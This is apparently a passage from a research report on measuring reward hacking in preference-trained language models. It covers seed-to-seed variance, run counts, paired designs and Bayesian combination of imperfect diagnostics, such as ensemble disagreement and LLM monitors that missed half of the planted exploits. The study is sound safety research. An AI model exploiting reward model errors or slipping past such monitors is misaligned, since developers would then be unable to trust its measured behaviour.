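Few published estimates show how much preference training varies between seeds. Liu, Xu and colleagues repeated their training with three seeds and measured how often the models sided with one group. The typical standard deviation was 1.2 to 2.3 points when two-stage training ended with DPO and 2.5 to 6.4 points when it ended with GRPO. It reached 7.6 points in one three-stage sequence. The 10 points assumed above are cautious by comparison, but these models answered multiple-choice questions, and the prevalence of an exploit in open-ended answers may vary more.

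Style can vary much more between runs than accuracy does. In *QLPO* (2026), three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Their response length averaged 9,256 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,076, or 12% of the mean. A pilot study should therefore measure the variation of the exploit itself.

The variation can also differ between arms. In *Patterning in Practice*, the standard deviation of reward model accuracy on the Easy part of RM-Bench was 0.3 points with the original data and 3.0 points after reweighting. Exploit rates can be even more uneven across runs, because some policies never find an error that others exploit fully. An average of 70% might mean that every run is near 70%, or that seven runs in ten reach 100% and three stay at 0%. In the second case, the standard deviation is 46 points, and detecting a 15-point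 difference would take about 146 runs per arm. Plotting each run separately would show which case applies. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), also by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, compares how well different tests handle unequal variances and results that are not normally distributed.

Each run should repeat every random step, including the training of the reward model. Seven online policies trained against the same reward model show what that model rewards, but not how often training on those labels would produce such a model.

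Researchers can reduce the number of runs by giving the arms the same prompts, response pairs and seed, then analysing the difference within each pair of runs. If the results of paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, and the approximation gives about four pairs instead of seven runs per arm. Singh and colleagues used up to 60 paired seeds to detect gains as small as 0.8 points. Researchers have to measure the correlation, because even runs with the same seed can diverge.

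### Combining imperfect diagnostics

Developers who find an exploit in a finished model can rarely do dozens of training runs. They may instead have diagnostics that need less compute but are often wrong, such as ensemble disagreement. If they know the error rates, they can combine the results using Bayes' rule.

Suppose a test flags 80% of discovered exploits and 30% of inherited ones (these rates are invented too). A flag then multiplies the odds of a discovered exploit by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67. If both origins were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the exploit was discovered rises from 50% to 73%. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the exploit, the odds rise to 7.1 to 1 and the probability to 88%. If the second test does not flag it, the probability falls to 43%.

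The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one exploit in five is discovered, two flags give a probability of 64% instead of 88%. This is the probability that the labels did not favour the exploit, not the share of the reward that came from reward model error.

Two tests are independent if, among exploits of the same origin, the result of one gives no information about the result of the other. Tests that use the same reward models usually aren't independent. Suppose one test measures ensemble disagreement, and the other checks whether the exploit disappears when new policies train against other members of the ensemble. If all members reward repetition at the end of a response because of their shared base model, they will agree on the score and the exploit will return under each of them, so both tests will miss the same discovered exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues found that when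 one reward model picked the best response, others from the same pretraining run also overestimated that response's quality.

Treating such tests as independent counts the same evidence twice. Suppose that 74% of discovered exploits and 25% of inherited ones get flags from both tests, instead of the 64% and 9% that independence would imply. Two flags then give a 75% probability that the exploit is a discovered one, only two points more than the 73% from one flag. A better second test would draw on different evidence, such as labellers' choices between responses that differ only in the exploit. Even then, the two tests should use different prompts where possible, since tests on one audit set can both miss whatever that set doesn't cover, as the theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* implies.

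Researchers could measure the missing error rates on planted exploits, because they know where those exploits came from. Wang and colleagues did part of this with CHERRL, the environment with planted judge biases. They tested two simple monitors, in which a language model read samples from fixed points in training. Each monitor missed three of the six exploits. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. All six runs contained an exploit, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. None of the exploits came from preference labels, so the runs also can't be used to estimate how often a test would mistake an inherited exploit for a discovered one.

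Repeating the four-arm experiment with many features would provide cases of both kinds. An exploit counts as discovered if it appears with clean labels, and a planted feature counts as inherited if it becomes much more common with biased labels than with clean ones. Researchers could run every diagnostic on every case and record which combinations of results occur, so they would not have to assume that the diagnostics' results are independent. With about 60 cases of each kind, they could estimate a rate near 80% to within 10 percentage points.

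These cases are better suited to ensemble tests than CHERRL's, because a fixed bonus adds the same amount to every reward model's score and so causes no disagreement, whereas errors that arise in training can differ between models. The planted preferences should also be as weak as natural ones, because a test that detects a feature preferred in every comparison may miss one preferred in 60% of them.
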